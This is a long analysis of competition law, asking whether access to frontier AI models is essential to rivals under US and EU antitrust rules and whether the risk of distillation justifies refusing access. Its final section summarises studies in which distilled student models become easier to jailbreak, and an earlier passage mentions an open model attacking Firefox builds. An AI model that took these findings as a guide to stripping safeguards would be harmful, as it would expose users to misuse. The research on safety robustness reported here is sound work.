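Falling prices also limit how long a model stays essential. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Astra from Cursor in August, and by mid-November GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol is also an OpenAI model, so it was no use to Cursor, but Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5 both scored higher than Astra.

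### Market shares and switching

The Menlo Ventures estimate is of enterprise spending at the end of 2025, when the market was changing fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times.

Such uneven growth can quickly change which company leads the market. If those rates held for a year, Anthropic's lead of 40 to 27 would become roughly 400 to 95, and its share of the two companies' combined sales would rise from 60% to 81%. Tenfold growth can't continue for long, and the calculation leaves out Google. Still, a court that looked only at the 2025 shares could miss a company growing past the 65% share that some lawyers treat as the minimum for a monopoly.

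Whether such a lead would last depends partly on network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. Slawson expects them to favour the leaders, since more customers bring more feedback and more apps. He adds that training costs and scarce chips keep newcomers out, while falling computing costs and diminishing returns from larger models help them catch up. But *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that a model's popularity isn't why people choose it. It notes that GPT-4 was far ahead of the alternatives in September 2023, but sixteen laboratories had beaten it by November 2024.

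The Mercatus paper is more convincing so far. By its figures, ChatGPT had about 60% of the chatbot market in January 2025, yet by the end of that year Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses. These are different markets, but the figures show that a huge user base didn't protect OpenAI in every market. Slawson's point about cost has held up better. He estimated that training GPT-4 cost about $100 million, which is already too much for an ordinary start-up.

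Users of a tool such as Cursor can switch models by picking another from a menu. Switching takes more work for a company that has built its own product on one model, because it may have spent months adjusting its prompts to that model and has to test everything again after a change. But AI developers replace their own models so often that a careful company has to do much of this work every few months anyway.

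Cursor would be the best test of whether a frontier model is essential to competitors, since OpenAI set 12 November as the date for withdrawing its models from Cursor. It would help to know what share of Cursor's requests went to each supplier before that date and how many users left afterwards, but OpenAI's announcement included neither figure. On test scores alone, Cursor could manage without OpenAI, but only if Anthropic and Google keep supplying a company that SpaceX owns, and Anthropic has already blocked SpaceX's AI division once.

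### Models that only some customers can buy

Most of the evidence so far concerns models on general sale. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale in November but gave only vetted groups access to Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model without Fable's guards. At the end of September, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, 2026) reported that Google would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now. Argon was collecting votes on Arena by mid-November, so that restriction may have been brief.

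A company that looks for flaws in its clients' software may want a model to write a working attack, which would prove that a flaw is real. If the safeguards on an ordinary account block the request, the company's market is limited to models that are both able and allowed to do this, and it may find only one or two sellers. If a developer gives access to a competing security firm but refuses this one, the ordinary versions of GPT and Gemini won't be adequate substitutes.

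Open models can partly substitute for frontier models. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3 attacked six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

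Half a year is a long time in security because defenders have to find flaws before attackers do, so a restricted cyber model is the most plausible essential facility among today's AI products. A firm refused access would still have to show that it competes with the developer, and the developer would have a serious safety reason for choosing its customers. Sometimes a government chooses them instead.

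Developers also have models they don't sell to anyone. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that an outside organisation called PSI used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. A rival would struggle to get a court to order the sale of a product that isn't on the market. But the developer can use such a model to build its next one, and that could matter more than any API ban.

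### Falling behind in research

If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best model improves fastest, and a rival without access to it falls further behind each year. The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data.

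METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Its main calculation gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

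Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. The estimate also rests largely on tests with clear right answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks its research methods are worth hiding from them.

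If the estimate is right and a rival is stuck at the old pace, after a year Anthropic would have made two years' worth of progress and the rival one. The rival would then be a year behind, measured at the old pace, which is three times the average lag of open models in the first half of 2026. A model that gave its owner that advantage might well be essential to competitors.

That hasn't happened to the other big laboratories. Fifteen months after losing most of its access to Claude, OpenAI was three points behind on one index and level on another. Google briefly took the lead this November. Both companies can use their own models to speed up their research. The METR estimate is therefore evidence that a laboratory needs a strong model, but not that the model has to be Claude.

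The usual list of substitutes is misleading for a new laboratory that has no frontier model of its own. A coding start-up can switch from one closed developer to another, but the laboratory faces a no-competition clause in each developer's terms. It can use open models, which are some months behind, or break those terms. A court would normally examine each developer's refusal separately, and each developer could truthfully say that the others sell something just as good.

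### A tool, a product input or training data

A rival may want a model as a tool for its own engineers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumes the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

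Even if Kwa is right, whether a model is essential depends on how much better it is than the next best tool. If Claude multiplied a team's output by 2.2 and the best alternative by 2.0, losing Claude would reduce the team's output by about 9%. A well-funded laboratory could survive that setback. A model is not essential as a tool while alternatives are this close, except perhaps for a new laboratory that obeys every developer's terms.

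Product companies depend on models more directly, because a coding assistant can't work without one. Still, they rarely need a specific model when several are good. A tool that advertises every leading model will look worse if one is missing, and it may lose the customers who preferred that model. Losing access to all the closed models at once would be much worse, given the open models' scores on FrontierCode. So product companies probably need access to at least one or two of the best models, but no single model is essential.

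The claim that competitors need a particular frontier model is weakest for training data. Laboratories have trained strong models without a competitor's outputs, and a company that wants machine-written examples can get them from an open model. It needs a particular frontier model only if it wants to reproduce that model's abilities cheaply by training on its outputs, which is called distillation, and saving money this way doesn't make access essential. However, if some open models are only slightly behind closed ones because of distillation, stopping it would also weaken the substitutes that make closed models replaceable.

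### What would change the answer

A lasting lead would matter most. If one developer stayed a year ahead on work that customers pay for, and kept those customers after raising its prices, the relevant market might include only that developer's models. METR's estimate makes this more plausible than it was in 2025. Competitors' scores falling steadily behind would be a sign of such a lead, which a single record score can't establish.

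The answer could also change without any developer pulling ahead. If Anthropic and Google followed OpenAI in refusing to supply Cursor, Cursor would have to rely on SpaceX's models and open ones, even if other customers could still buy many strong models. Developers might also start reserving their best general models for selected customers, as they now do with some versions that have dangerous skills. Each developer would then face fewer competitors for the remaining customers' business.

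Competitors could also lose open models as a fallback. Interconnects expects Chinese laboratories to start having trouble raising money as soon as late 2026, and expects this to affect their models three to nine months later. A start-up that had been counting on a free download would then need a closed developer's permission to stay in business.

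## Does European law demand more?

European law would give a coding company that loses access to a model a stronger case than American law does, if the developer is dominant. Under Article 102 of the EU treaty, the company doesn't have to show that the developer gave up profit by refusing access. In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that a dominant firm that builds a platform for others may have to admit a company even if that company could survive without the platform.

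Dominance is the European counterpart of monopoly power, and a firm can have it with a smaller market share. European courts presume that a firm with 50% of a market is dominant. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, considers dominance unlikely below 40%, though British Airways lost a case with a share slightly below that. Anthropic's estimated 40% of enterprise spending at the end of 2025 is therefore borderline in Europe, while some American lawyers put the minimum for monopoly power at about 65%. The Commission would also consider how easily customers can switch. Because the lead among frontier models changes so often, a developer with 40% would have a good argument that it is not dominant.

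### When a competitor must have no alternative

European courts also start from a firm's freedom to choose its customers, and they override it only in exceptional circumstances. *Magill* (1995) was such a case. RTE, the BBC and the publisher of ITV's listings each sold a weekly guide to their own programmes in Ireland. When an Irish publisher, Magill, brought out a single guide to all of them, they used their copyright in the listings to stop it. The Court of Justice ruled against them because nobody else could supply the listings, viewers wanted a combined guide that didn't exist, and the refusal to license the listings kept competitors out of the market for weekly guides without any good reason.

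*Bronner* (1998) shows how hard it is to meet this standard. Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, an Austrian daily with less than 4% of national circulation. A much larger competitor, Mediaprint, ran the only nationwide newspaper home-delivery system, and Bronner wanted to pay to use it. The Court required him to prove that a refusal would probably eliminate all competition from his newspaper, that Mediaprint had no objective justification, and that the service was indispensable, meaning it had no actual or potential substitute.

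Bronner could sell his paper by post and through shops and kiosks, even if those worked less well than home delivery. It was not enough that *Der Standard* was too small to pay for its own delivery network. He would have had to show that even a publisher with Mediaprint's circulation could not profitably build a second network alongside Mediaprint's.

*IMS Health* (2004) combined the tests from the two cases. IMS sold data on drug sales in Germany, which it divided into 1,860 areas, and claimed copyright in that structure. Drug companies had built their own systems around it, so a competitor that divided the country differently had trouble finding customers. The Court held that IMS could be required to license the structure only if it was indispensable, the competitor meant to offer something new, IMS had no justification for refusing, and the refusal would eliminate all competition in the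 market for such data.

Most claims against an AI developer would fail these tests. A coding company that loses access to Claude can buy GPT or Gemini, and *Bronner* doesn't require the substitute to be as good. The developer might also argue that the company's coding assistant isn't a new product because it is much like the developer's own. That argument depends on a court treating API access as a license of intellectual property, and it may not, because the customer never gets a copy of the model.

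### Microsoft

European courts relaxed two of these conditions in the Commission's case against Microsoft. Sun Microsystems sold software for office servers, which handle jobs such as printing and file sharing for a group of computers. In 1998 it asked Microsoft for the technical information needed to make its servers work with Windows as smoothly as Microsoft's own did. Microsoft refused, and in 2004 the Commission fined it €497 million and ordered it to give competitors the information on reasonable terms. What is now the General Court upheld the fine and the disclosure order in 2007.

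Sun's servers could already work with Windows to some extent, but the court asked whether competitors could remain viable without closer integration. The refusal only had to risk eliminating effective competition, even if a few competitors survived in niches. The Commission did not have to identify a particular new product. The court accepted that the refusal held back technical development, which Article 102 mentions expressly. This approach would help a coding company, because it could argue that it cannot compete properly using the models it can still access, without having to show that it would go out of business.

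Getting Microsoft to comply took years. In 2006 the Commission fined it another €280.5 million because its documentation was incomplete and inaccurate. They also fought over price. Microsoft first asked for 2.98% of a competitor's product revenue for the information and 3.87% for a license to the related patents. By October 2007 it had lowered this to a single payment of €10,000 for the information and an optional 0.4% for the patents. The Commission fined it €899 million for what it had charged until then, and the General Court reduced that to €860 million in 2012, fourteen years after Sun's request.

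Novell lost its American case over other Windows interfaces the following year because it couldn't show that Microsoft had sacrificed profit, which nobody had to show in Europe.

### When a competitor can manage without access

In 1974, long before *Bronner*, the Court of Justice ruled for a customer whose supplier had become its competitor. Commercial Solvents dominated the supply of a raw material for a tuberculosis drug. It decided to make the drug itself and stopped supplying Zoja, an Italian drug maker. The Court held that this was an abuse. A dominant AI developer that launched a coding tool and then cut off a coding company would be doing something similar.

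The law firm Steptoe makes the same distinction in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. A first-time refusal is generally unlawful only if access is indispensable, but the Commission can prove an abuse more easily when a firm withdraws access it has already given.

*Slovak Telekom* (2021) added an exception for companies that already have a duty to supply. Slovak Telekom owned the telephone lines to homes across the country, and the national regulator had ordered it to let competitors use them. The Commission fined it for offering unfair terms and squeezing its competitors' margins. The Court of Justice held that the Commission didn't need to prove indispensability, because the regulator had already barred Slovak Telekom from refusing access. In *Trinko*, the US Supreme Court drew almost the opposite conclusion from a similar regulatory duty.

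No European law obliges developers to sell model access to competitors, so this exception doesn't help a company that has lost access completely. The ruling is more useful to a customer that still has access but is treated badly, because the Court distinguished unfair terms from outright refusals. In Europe, a dominant supplier can break the law with poor service or a price squeeze even if it could lawfully have refused to deal at all. The internet providers in *linkLine* made a similar argument and lost.

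The most important exception for AI comes from *Android Auto*, the February 2025 ruling. Android Auto is Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Enel, an Italian energy group, had an app for finding and booking charging stations for electric cars, and in 2018 it asked Google to make the app work on Android Auto. Google refused, citing security and the resources it would need to create a template for charging apps. It already had templates for media and messaging apps. Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million in 2021. Google argued that access was not indispensable, and drivers could still use Enel's app on their phones.

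The Court of Justice had already limited *Bronner* in other situations, such as the Lithuanian Railways case, where a dominant company had destroyed the asset that others wanted to use (Clifford Chance, 2025). In *Android Auto* the Court went further and held that indispensability doesn't matter if the dominant firm developed its platform for other companies to use, rather than solely for its own business. A refusal can then be an abuse if access would make the other company's app more attractive to consumers and the refusal is capable of harming competition.

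This makes some sense. A company that must share something it built for itself may regret having built it. Having to admit one more app to a platform that already serves outsiders does less to discourage companies from building platforms.

But the exception could be broad. *Android Auto*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer competition law blog, argues that European courts have gradually moved from protecting access that competitors need to protecting access they find convenient. Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, a competition law scholar, thinks Bronner would probably have won under the new rule, according to PYMNTS. Mediaprint already delivered another publisher's newspaper, so Bronner could have argued that Mediaprint's delivery system was open to others.

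The Commission published draft guidelines on exclusionary abuses in August 2024 and planned to adopt the final version in 2025. The draft required proof of indispensability for a refusal to supply but not for other restrictions on access. It is a poor guide to how far *Android Auto* extends because it came out six months before that ruling. Guidelines also can't overrule the Court.

### WhatsApp and the competing chatbots

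The closest AI case so far involves WhatsApp's API, which companies use to exchange messages with their customers. In 2023 Elcano, a Spanish company, began using it to offer Luzia, a general-purpose chatbot that people could message like any other contact. OpenAI added ChatGPT to WhatsApp in late 2024. Interaction, a Californian start-up, designed its assistant, Poke, to work inside messaging apps.

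On 15 October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed its terms to bar AI companies from using the WhatsApp API to offer a chatbot as their main service. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders. The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing chatbots from 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in WhatsApp.

Italy acted first. Its competition authority, AGCM (2025), was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in November it extended that investigation to the new terms. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms temporarily, after finding that they might cause serious and irreparable harm to competition (*A576*, 2025). It estimated that WhatsApp and Messenger, Meta's other messaging app, together had 60–70% of the EU messaging app market by monthly users.

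The chatbot companies gave the Italian authority some evidence of how losing a channel affects their user numbers. When Elcano tried to move its WhatsApp users to its own app in 2024, its monthly users fell by 50–60%. This time it expected 25–50% of them to follow at best, and 0–20% at worst. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had gained tens of millions of users on WhatsApp, most of them new to it, and that few switched to its app when encouraged to. Both companies wanted the authority to intervene, so their forecasts may be too pessimistic, but Elcano's 2024 experience is harder to dismiss.

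Meta pointed out that Gemini, Grok and Claude had succeeded without being on WhatsApp, which would be a strong argument under *Bronner*. Elcano replied that large companies have other ways to reach people, and that the ban mainly hurt smaller ones. Meta also said that chatbots had strained systems it had not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). OpenAI had offered to help pay for the infrastructure, and Elcano had suggested exempting certain types of messages, but neither proposal succeeded.

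The European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025, at first leaving Italy to the Italian authority. In February it told Meta it might order a return to the old terms. In March Meta let the chatbots back in for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. By then Brazil's competition authority had also suspended the ban there, with daily fines of R$250,000, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026).

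On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that had applied before October, under which access was free. Its reasoning in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) is close to that in *Android Auto*. It described the API as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", and concluded provisionally that Meta had refused access to it. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

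Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* notes that the Commission has used this power only twice since gaining it in 2004. The other case was against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019.

Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". It is fair to ask why OpenAI should get for free what an airline pays for. But Interaction had told the Italian authority that Meta already charged for the kind of messages Poke exchanged with its users, so the old terms may not have been free for everyone.

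Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order, but Meta has an encouraging precedent. According to Steptoe, the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health in 2001, and a court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted both the legal reasoning and the claim of irreparable harm. The Commission later withdrew the measures.

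The main investigation continues and has no deadline, and lawyers disagree about what the Commission will have to prove. Steptoe expects a dispute over whether WhatsApp is indispensable to other assistants or merely attractive. A Wolters Kluwer blog post, *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, argues that *Android Auto* has already settled the point, because Meta clearly built the API for other companies. The Commission has prepared for both possibilities. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full text of the June decision rejects Meta's argument that competitors did not need WhatsApp.

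In December 2025, OpenAI asked the Italian authority to keep WhatsApp open to chatbots. That request sits awkwardly with its own decision the following August, when it told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor. Meta had given existing chatbots three months to leave WhatsApp, and OpenAI gave Cursor about two and a half months. OpenAI can fairly reply that WhatsApp reaches well over half of the EU's population, while Cursor can offer its users several other good models.

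### Would a model API count as an open platform?

A public model API probably falls within the rule in *Android Auto*. The developer built it so that other companies could put the model into their products, and it publishes prices and instructions for them. A developer could object that its terms have never allowed competitors to use the API. But Google had never opened Android Auto to charging apps either, and the Court did not treat that as decisive.

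The better objection is that an API is a product for sale rather than a platform. Enel already had a working app and wanted Google to connect it to a system drivers used, whereas a coding company wants to buy the most important part of its product from the AI developer. If everything a firm makes for sale counts as an open platform, *Bronner* covers little except what firms keep for themselves. The Court's reasoning does point toward that result, though, because the Court contrasted a platform for others with infrastructure that a firm develops solely for its own needs.

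A developer's unreleased models would still come under *Bronner*, because nobody outside the company has access to them. Models that only vetted customers can use are harder to classify, because the developer has given some outsiders access but had a reason for choosing them.

A competing laboratory would also have a harder time than a coding company. Its own products don't run on the model, so it would have to explain how losing one tool is capable of harming competition when it can buy another. A coding company has to answer the same question, but its customers notice immediately when a model is missing. The coding company's survival wouldn't necessarily defeat its claim, since Enel's app remained available on phones throughout the dispute.

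### Security and capacity

A dominant developer could still refuse access for a good enough reason. The Court allowed Google to refuse an app if giving it access would compromise the security or integrity of Android Auto, or if it was technically impossible. The lack of a template did not justify refusal. Google would have to create one within a reasonable time, but could ask for an appropriate financial contribution.

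A developer that limits a dangerous cyber model to vetted customers could probably justify this on security grounds, especially if it applied the same checks to companies that don't compete with it. That justification fits OpenAI's worry about Cursor less easily, because OpenAI feared that the new owner would break its contract, and Cursor's requests did not threaten the operation of the API. European law also lets a dominant firm take reasonable steps to protect its commercial interests, which could include preventing distillation. But the Commission would ask whether audits or usage limits could deal with the risk without cutting off the customer.

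Capacity is a more serious problem for a model than for a messaging service, because every answer uses expensive chips. A developer whose servers are full can't supply everyone, but it would still have to explain why it cut off a competitor instead of reducing every customer's allowance or turning away new customers. Meta's similar argument failed at the interim stage, and Anthropic's argument about Windsurf would probably fail too.

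A developer might try to avoid these arguments by offering access at a very high price. The Microsoft and WhatsApp cases suggest that the Commission would treat such an offer as a refusal.

### The Digital Markets Act and the Data Act

The EU's newer digital laws do little to help a customer whose supplier stops serving it. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes a fixed list of duties on large companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers for services such as app stores, search engines and operating systems. The law has no separate category for frontier models. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* concludes that AI assistants do not fall squarely within its scope either, at least for now.

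Meta is a gatekeeper for WhatsApp, but the Commission still had to use Article 102 against it because, as Steptoe explains, none of the DMA's duties fitted the case. The DMA requires WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services that ask for it, but this doesn't help a chatbot provider that wants to use the business API.

The Digital Markets Act can help AI companies reach users through another company's devices. In July 2026 the European Commission told Google to give competing assistants equal access to features on Android phones, and Hausfeld reports that Google must carry out most of the measures by 1 August 2027. OpenAI may therefore get better access to Android phones, but the decision doesn't give anyone a right to buy access to Gemini.

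The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to switch between cloud services. Providers can't require more than two months' notice, and they have to help customers move their data. From January 2027 they can't charge for switching. Even if a model API counts as a cloud service, these rights are for customers who want to leave, and Cursor wanted to stay.

Another part of the Data Act might help with sudden cutoffs. When one business imposes standard terms about data on another, the act presumes that a right to terminate at unreasonably short notice is unfair, and unfair terms are not binding. A company that got five days' notice, as Windsurf did, could try this argument, but it would have to persuade a court that its contract was about data in the relevant sense. At best it would gain some time to move to another model.

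### The same cutoff in Europe and the United States

Suppose again that a competing laboratory buys a coding company and the developer ends that company's access, but this time the developer has 55% of the relevant market.

| Issue | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A 55% market share | Courts presume dominance | Probably too low for monopoly power |
| The coding company can use other models | Weakens its claim but may not defeat it | Makes monopoly power harder to prove and would probably defeat an essential-facilities claim |
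| The developer makes more money by refusing | Not a defence in itself | Probably defeats the claim |
| The developer offers access at an unaffordable price | Can amount to a refusal | Lawful if the developer had no duty to supply |
| The developer fears distillation | It must show that the refusal is proportionate | A plausible business reason may be enough |

In the United States, the coding company would probably lose before a court considered the developer's reasons for denying access. In Europe it would have a serious case, and the result would depend mostly on whether the developer could have controlled the risk of distillation with a milder restriction. But at current market shares the company might well lose in both places, because no developer is clearly dominant.

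If a coding company that had lost access to a model did win in Europe, it might not have to wait for a final ruling. The Commission ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp about eight months after the ban began, which is quick for a competition case but slow for a start-up that has lost its main supplier. That order applies only within the European Economic Area, so a similar one could restore the model for the coding company's users in Milan but not for those in San Francisco.

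## Does the risk of distillation justify a refusal?

The risk of distillation is the best reason a developer can give for turning a competitor away. Distillation is cheap, and several Chinese laboratories appear to have done it on a large scale. But refusing service does not reliably prevent it, since Anthropic was already refusing to serve the laboratories it accuses of distilling its models. Milder measures should work about as well as refusal against a customer that signs a contract in its own name. The exception is a customer whose owner has distilled the developer's models before and can't be trusted to stop.

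### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". Training adjusts the student to reduce the cross-entropy between the two:

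loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher has to continue "The court dismissed the" and gives "case" 70%, "claim" 20% and "suit" 10%. A student that gives them 50%, 30% and 20% has a loss of about 0.89. The loss is lowest, about 0.80, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

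Developers often combine this with ordinary training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) gives equal weight to matching the teacher and to predicting reference answers. Its version of the formula subtracts the teacher's own uncertainty, but the student can't affect that quantity, so subtracting it doesn't change which student is best.

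An API that returns only text hides these probabilities. The customer sees that the teacher wrote "case" but not how likely "claim" was. The customer can still fine-tune a student on the text, which means raising the probability of whatever the teacher wrote. Over many samples this pushes the student in the same direction as the formula, since "case" will turn up about 70% of the time, but it takes far more answers to convey the same information. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes the Interconnects newsletter, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original technique is impossible through a commercial API. Most of what people now call distillation is training on machine-written examples.

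To distill a teacher model, a laboratory writes a large set of prompts, collects the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that such a dataset usually has around a million prompts and that finding good ones is often the hardest part. The answers are much harder to learn from without the teacher's reasoning traces. The laboratory can also use the teacher to grade its own model's answers.

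The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the student model tries problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The student has to make these attempts itself, so the laboratory can't buy them from another company and needs its own chips, practice problems and engineers.

### What it costs

Anthropic's accusation in February involved about 16 million exchanges with Claude. At an illustrative length of 2,000 tokens per answer and an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would total 32 billion tokens and cost $480,000. Lambert guesses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion in total, which would cost $2.25 million to $6 million at the same price.

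Slawson estimated that training GPT-4 cost about $100 million, so the answers would cost between 0.5% and 6% of that. Newer frontier models have probably cost more to train, which would make the percentage smaller. A laboratory may not need that much text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. At $15 per million tokens, that much text would cost $60,000.

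However, the comparison leaves out most of what the copying laboratory spends. The laboratory has to train a base model before it can fine-tune it, pay for reinforcement learning afterwards, and run experiments to find out which data helps. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), two of the laboratories that US officials accuse of distillation, use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. The comparison also leaves out what the developer charges for prompts.

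Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a laboratory get close to frontier abilities with several times less computing power overall, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so by Epoch AI's estimate, distillation narrows that gap but probably doesn't close it.

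### What the Chinese laboratories took

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks the February figures down by company. Together, the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, often through resellers that hid who the customer was.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
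| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it identified all three with high confidence from network addresses and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax in the middle of collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

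Outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. It has long supported tighter controls on chip exports to China, and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. Still, I doubt it invented the accounts. I'm less sure how much the answers improved anyone's model, because we can't tell that from the number of exchanges.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), went much further in a joint advisory in September. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

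Some of the details are odd. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until August. Perhaps the agencies meant later updates to DeepSeek's models. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert had argued the month before that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have helped K3. The agencies may have intelligence that he lacks, but the discrepancy over GPT-5 is a reason to be cautious about their claim.

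China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese firms for distillation. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The commerce ministry has a point about the technique, but Xinhua's report includes no response to the allegation about fake accounts.

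Several researchers doubt that distillation is central to rivals' progress. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At 2,000 tokens each, they would have cost about $4,500. He thinks the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could have meaningfully improved their models, but that it would be hard to measure how many months it helped them catch up. He also notes that a stronger teacher model sometimes produces a worse student model, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

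Beren (2026) is more dismissive in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, arguing that the big gains come from reinforcement learning and that distilled examples mainly give it a better starting point. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason without any such examples, though less efficiently. If Chinese laboratories lost access to Claude, they could pay Chinese experts to write out solutions, much as American laboratories already pay American ones.

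Lambert and Beren both have a stake in this, since Lambert builds open models partly from other models' outputs and Beren says his company, Zyphra, distills too. But their account fits the technical steps better than the advisory does, and Epoch AI, which has less of a stake, also doubts that distillation can explain everything. Distillation probably saves a capable laboratory time and money, particularly in areas where it is weak, but it won't turn an ordinary company into a frontier developer.

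### Do the safeguards survive?

Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. It didn't publish a test of this claim. Other researchers have run tests, mostly on small models.

Budathoki and colleagues distilled three families of models on harmless instructions, then tested the student models with harmful requests. After distillation, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 12% to 40% for a small Llama model on one test, and from 16% to 51% for a Gemma model on another. But the same Gemma model reached 53% when it was trained on the same data without a teacher, so at least some of the damage came from further training of any kind. When the training examples lacked the special markers that chatbots use to separate speakers, distillation raised the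 Gemma figure only to 19%.

Training a model on another model's safe answers doesn't necessarily make it safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained student models on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, and the students became easier to manipulate. The success rate of attacks on one Gemma model rose from 5.0% to 21.6%. In *DART* (2026), a student model learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe.

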